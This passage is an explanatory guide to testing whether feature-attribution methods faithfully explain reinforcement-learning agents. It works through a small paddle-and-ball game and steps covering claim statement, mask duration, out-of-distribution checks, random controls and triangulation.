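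*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests explanations of agents in the open-world game Crafter. It likewise treats edited states as inherently faithful evidence, because the agent's decision confirms each result, and SHAP values as useful but potentially noisy. An edited state may still be a poor guide to normal play if the agent would never reach it.

Conditional removal can sometimes settle the claim about the task without any training. The averaged policy scores 10 without the paddle, which proves that the game can be played perfectly without it. A bad score would not have proved the opposite, because the averaged policy only imitates the original agent, and a new agent might still have found a better way to play.

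None of the attribution tests supports the claim about concepts. Researchers usually test that claim with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's internal activations. In normal play, a probe for "the ball is on the left" would be right 100% of the time on the small agent, even though the agent ignores the ball. If the experimenter placed the paddle at random, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

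*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns that a successful probe shows only that a concept can be read from the activations. Changing the activations can show an effect under the tested conditions. This is stronger evidence that the agent uses the signal, but it doesn't identify the concept either. Flipping the small agent's internal signal would make the agent change sides whether the signal stood for the ball or the paddle. Only states in which the ball and paddle indicate different sides can distinguish the two.

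*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind tests that use a probe and then delete part of the network's activity. The concept must sit in a few neurons or a small part of the activations, the deletion must remove all of it, and the change in behaviour must reflect only that concept. The third assumption fails for the small agent if the experimenter labels its signal "ball".

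### Step 1: state the claim

A report on such a test should begin with the exact claim, for example: "This agent's return over ten steps depends on the side of the opponent's paddle." The wording matters because researchers don't agree on what a correct attribution is, according to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025). The paper also cites a proof that, under very general assumptions, we can't conclude from a large positive attribution that a feature is important to a prediction.

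Lin and Liu propose a standard for papers on the internal workings of networks. Authors should state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu selected had a section devoted to these assumptions. Two coders also found no such section in a set of 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed sections in the main text.

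The claim should also specify whether it covers a single action, a single trajectory, or a whole policy. Rachum and colleagues sorted the papers from three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning by what each one explains, and counted 105 on single actions, 192 on whole policies, and only 11 on a single trajectory. An experimenter with a question about one run may therefore be tempted to use a method designed to explain single actions or whole policies.

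### Step 2: describe the mask and how long it lasts

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they do not present as a standard the field has adopted. The checklist includes the output being explained, the definition of a feature, the reference value, the meaning of "absent", and the random seeds. It is designed for single predictions, so it has no item for how long a mask lasts, which a report on an agent needs to include.

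In the small game, blanking the paddle for all ten steps costs 9.0 points. Blanking it at one randomly chosen step costs far less. An error at step $t$ loses the remaining $11-t$ points, and the agent makes that error half the time, so the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}0.5\,(11-t)=2.75.$$

Both figures are correct, but comparing a paddle masked throughout with a ball masked once would be meaningless. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) similarly requires researchers who compare studies of what causes disease to account for when, and for how long, people were exposed to the suspected cause.

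### Step 3: measure how unfamiliar the inputs and states became

Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar states need separate figures. Blanking the ball in the small game makes every input unfamiliar, but every state is still one that occurs in normal play, because the run ends before an error can lead to an unfamiliar state. Blanking does change how often the agent reaches each state. It reaches the tenth step in only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of runs, whereas it normally always does. When the paddle is placed at random, half the states never occur in normal play.

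In larger games, the experimenter needs a way to measure how much an altered image resembles ordinary data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives each altered image an "inlier score" for this resemblance and uses the scores to adjust the saliency map. Reporting the scores would also be useful, since adjusting the map can't recover what the network would have done with a natural image. The "validity" condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* suggests a simpler thing to report, which is whether the network saw such masks in training.

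Some evidence suggests that more natural replacements improve a test. *IBO* (2024), a study of microscope images, used a generative model to fill hidden areas with realistic healthy tissue. Compared with other fillings, the altered images differed less from the originals, and the ranking of attribution methods was much closer to a reference ranking. But the reference ranking was based on how well each attribution map overlapped a marked region. Sarpong and Commey caution that such measures mix plausibility with faithfulness, because a network may rely on something outside the region.

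The ordinary data used for comparison should come from the finished agent's own play. Beechey and Şimşek note that stored training experience can underrepresent the states that agent visits often.

### Step 4: add random and irrelevant-feature controls

A random control masks features in random order. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends including it along with the best order an exhaustive search can find, to give readers a lower and an upper reference point. A random order is a weak control when there are few features. In the small game, for example, the paddle comes first in half of random orders.

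*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports the comparison well. In each of 30 data series, it measured the gap between masking in attribution order and masking in random order. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion (p < 0.001) and 0.271 for insertion (p < 0.01). The study fixed one random seed so that others could reproduce these figures, but results from a single seed can't show how much the gap would vary across seeds.

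Beating a random order also doesn't prove that lost information caused the difference, because the two orders may leave holes of different shapes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds an intermediate control that masks a random selection of the pixels an attribution ranks highest. These holes fall in the same general area but are more scattered.

Controls can overturn a result that looks strong. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested methods that trace a language model's behaviour back to the training examples that taught it. The methods picked out the relevant examples at more than four times the rate of chance. But a control that ranked training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and matched or beat the best method on two of three seeds. On another measure,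 where 0.5 is chance, fresh responses from one unchanged model lowered a score from 0.624 to 0.526, which reversed the conclusion. These methods score training data rather than inputs, but input attributions need the same check for effects unrelated to the behaviour.

An irrelevant-feature control resembles what Lawlor and colleagues call a negative control exposure, which can't plausibly cause the outcome but is subject to the same biases as the suspected cause. One such control is to blank a patch of empty background, using the same colour and number of steps as when blanking the ball. If this also lowered the small agent's return to about 5.9, the drop from blanking the ball would no longer suggest that the agent relies on it.

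The experimenter needs enough runs for this comparison. With the ball blanked, the return of a single run has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If two masks had identical effects and each were tested on 100 runs, their average returns would still differ by more than half a point about a third of the time.

### Step 5: use at least two tests that fail differently

Lawlor and colleagues define *triangulation* as combining several approaches whose main biases are largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers should state each bias and, where possible, its direction. Ideally, some of the biases point in opposite directions. Applying several statistical methods to one dataset doesn't qualify, because they all share the same errors in the data. By the same reasoning, insertion and deletion tests that both use black squares are not independent evidence.

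The small agent shows why the direction of a test's bias matters. Blanking the ball lowers the score by 4.1 points because it leaves a strange patch, and conditional removal credits the ball with 4.5 points because the ball always matches the paddle. These errors have unrelated causes, but both overstate how much the agent uses the ball. It would be better to pair the blanking test with one that tends to miss reliance, such as moving the ball to the other side in single states while leaving the paddle in place. This test can overlook a feature that has a duplicate, but it doesn't create a blank patch. Here it would leave every action unchanged, which would cast doubt on the 4.1-point loss as evidence that the agent uses the ball.

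The experimenter could run two tests on the paddle, blanking it and placing it at random in the game, and record which side the agent chooses. The return falls to about 1.0 in both tests, and the agent's choices follow the paddle when it is placed at random. If the experimenter measured only the return, both tests could exaggerate how much the agent relies on the paddle, but disruption would not explain why the agent follows the paddle so exactly.

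*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* advises researchers to choose complementary approaches in advance, which also keeps them from picking whichever two tests agree. If the tests disagree, the report should include both results. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that the methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat absence the same way, and that neither result is a poor approximation. In the small game, retraining without the paddle gives 10 and blanking it gives 1.0. These results don't conflict, because the first is about the task and the second is about the agent.
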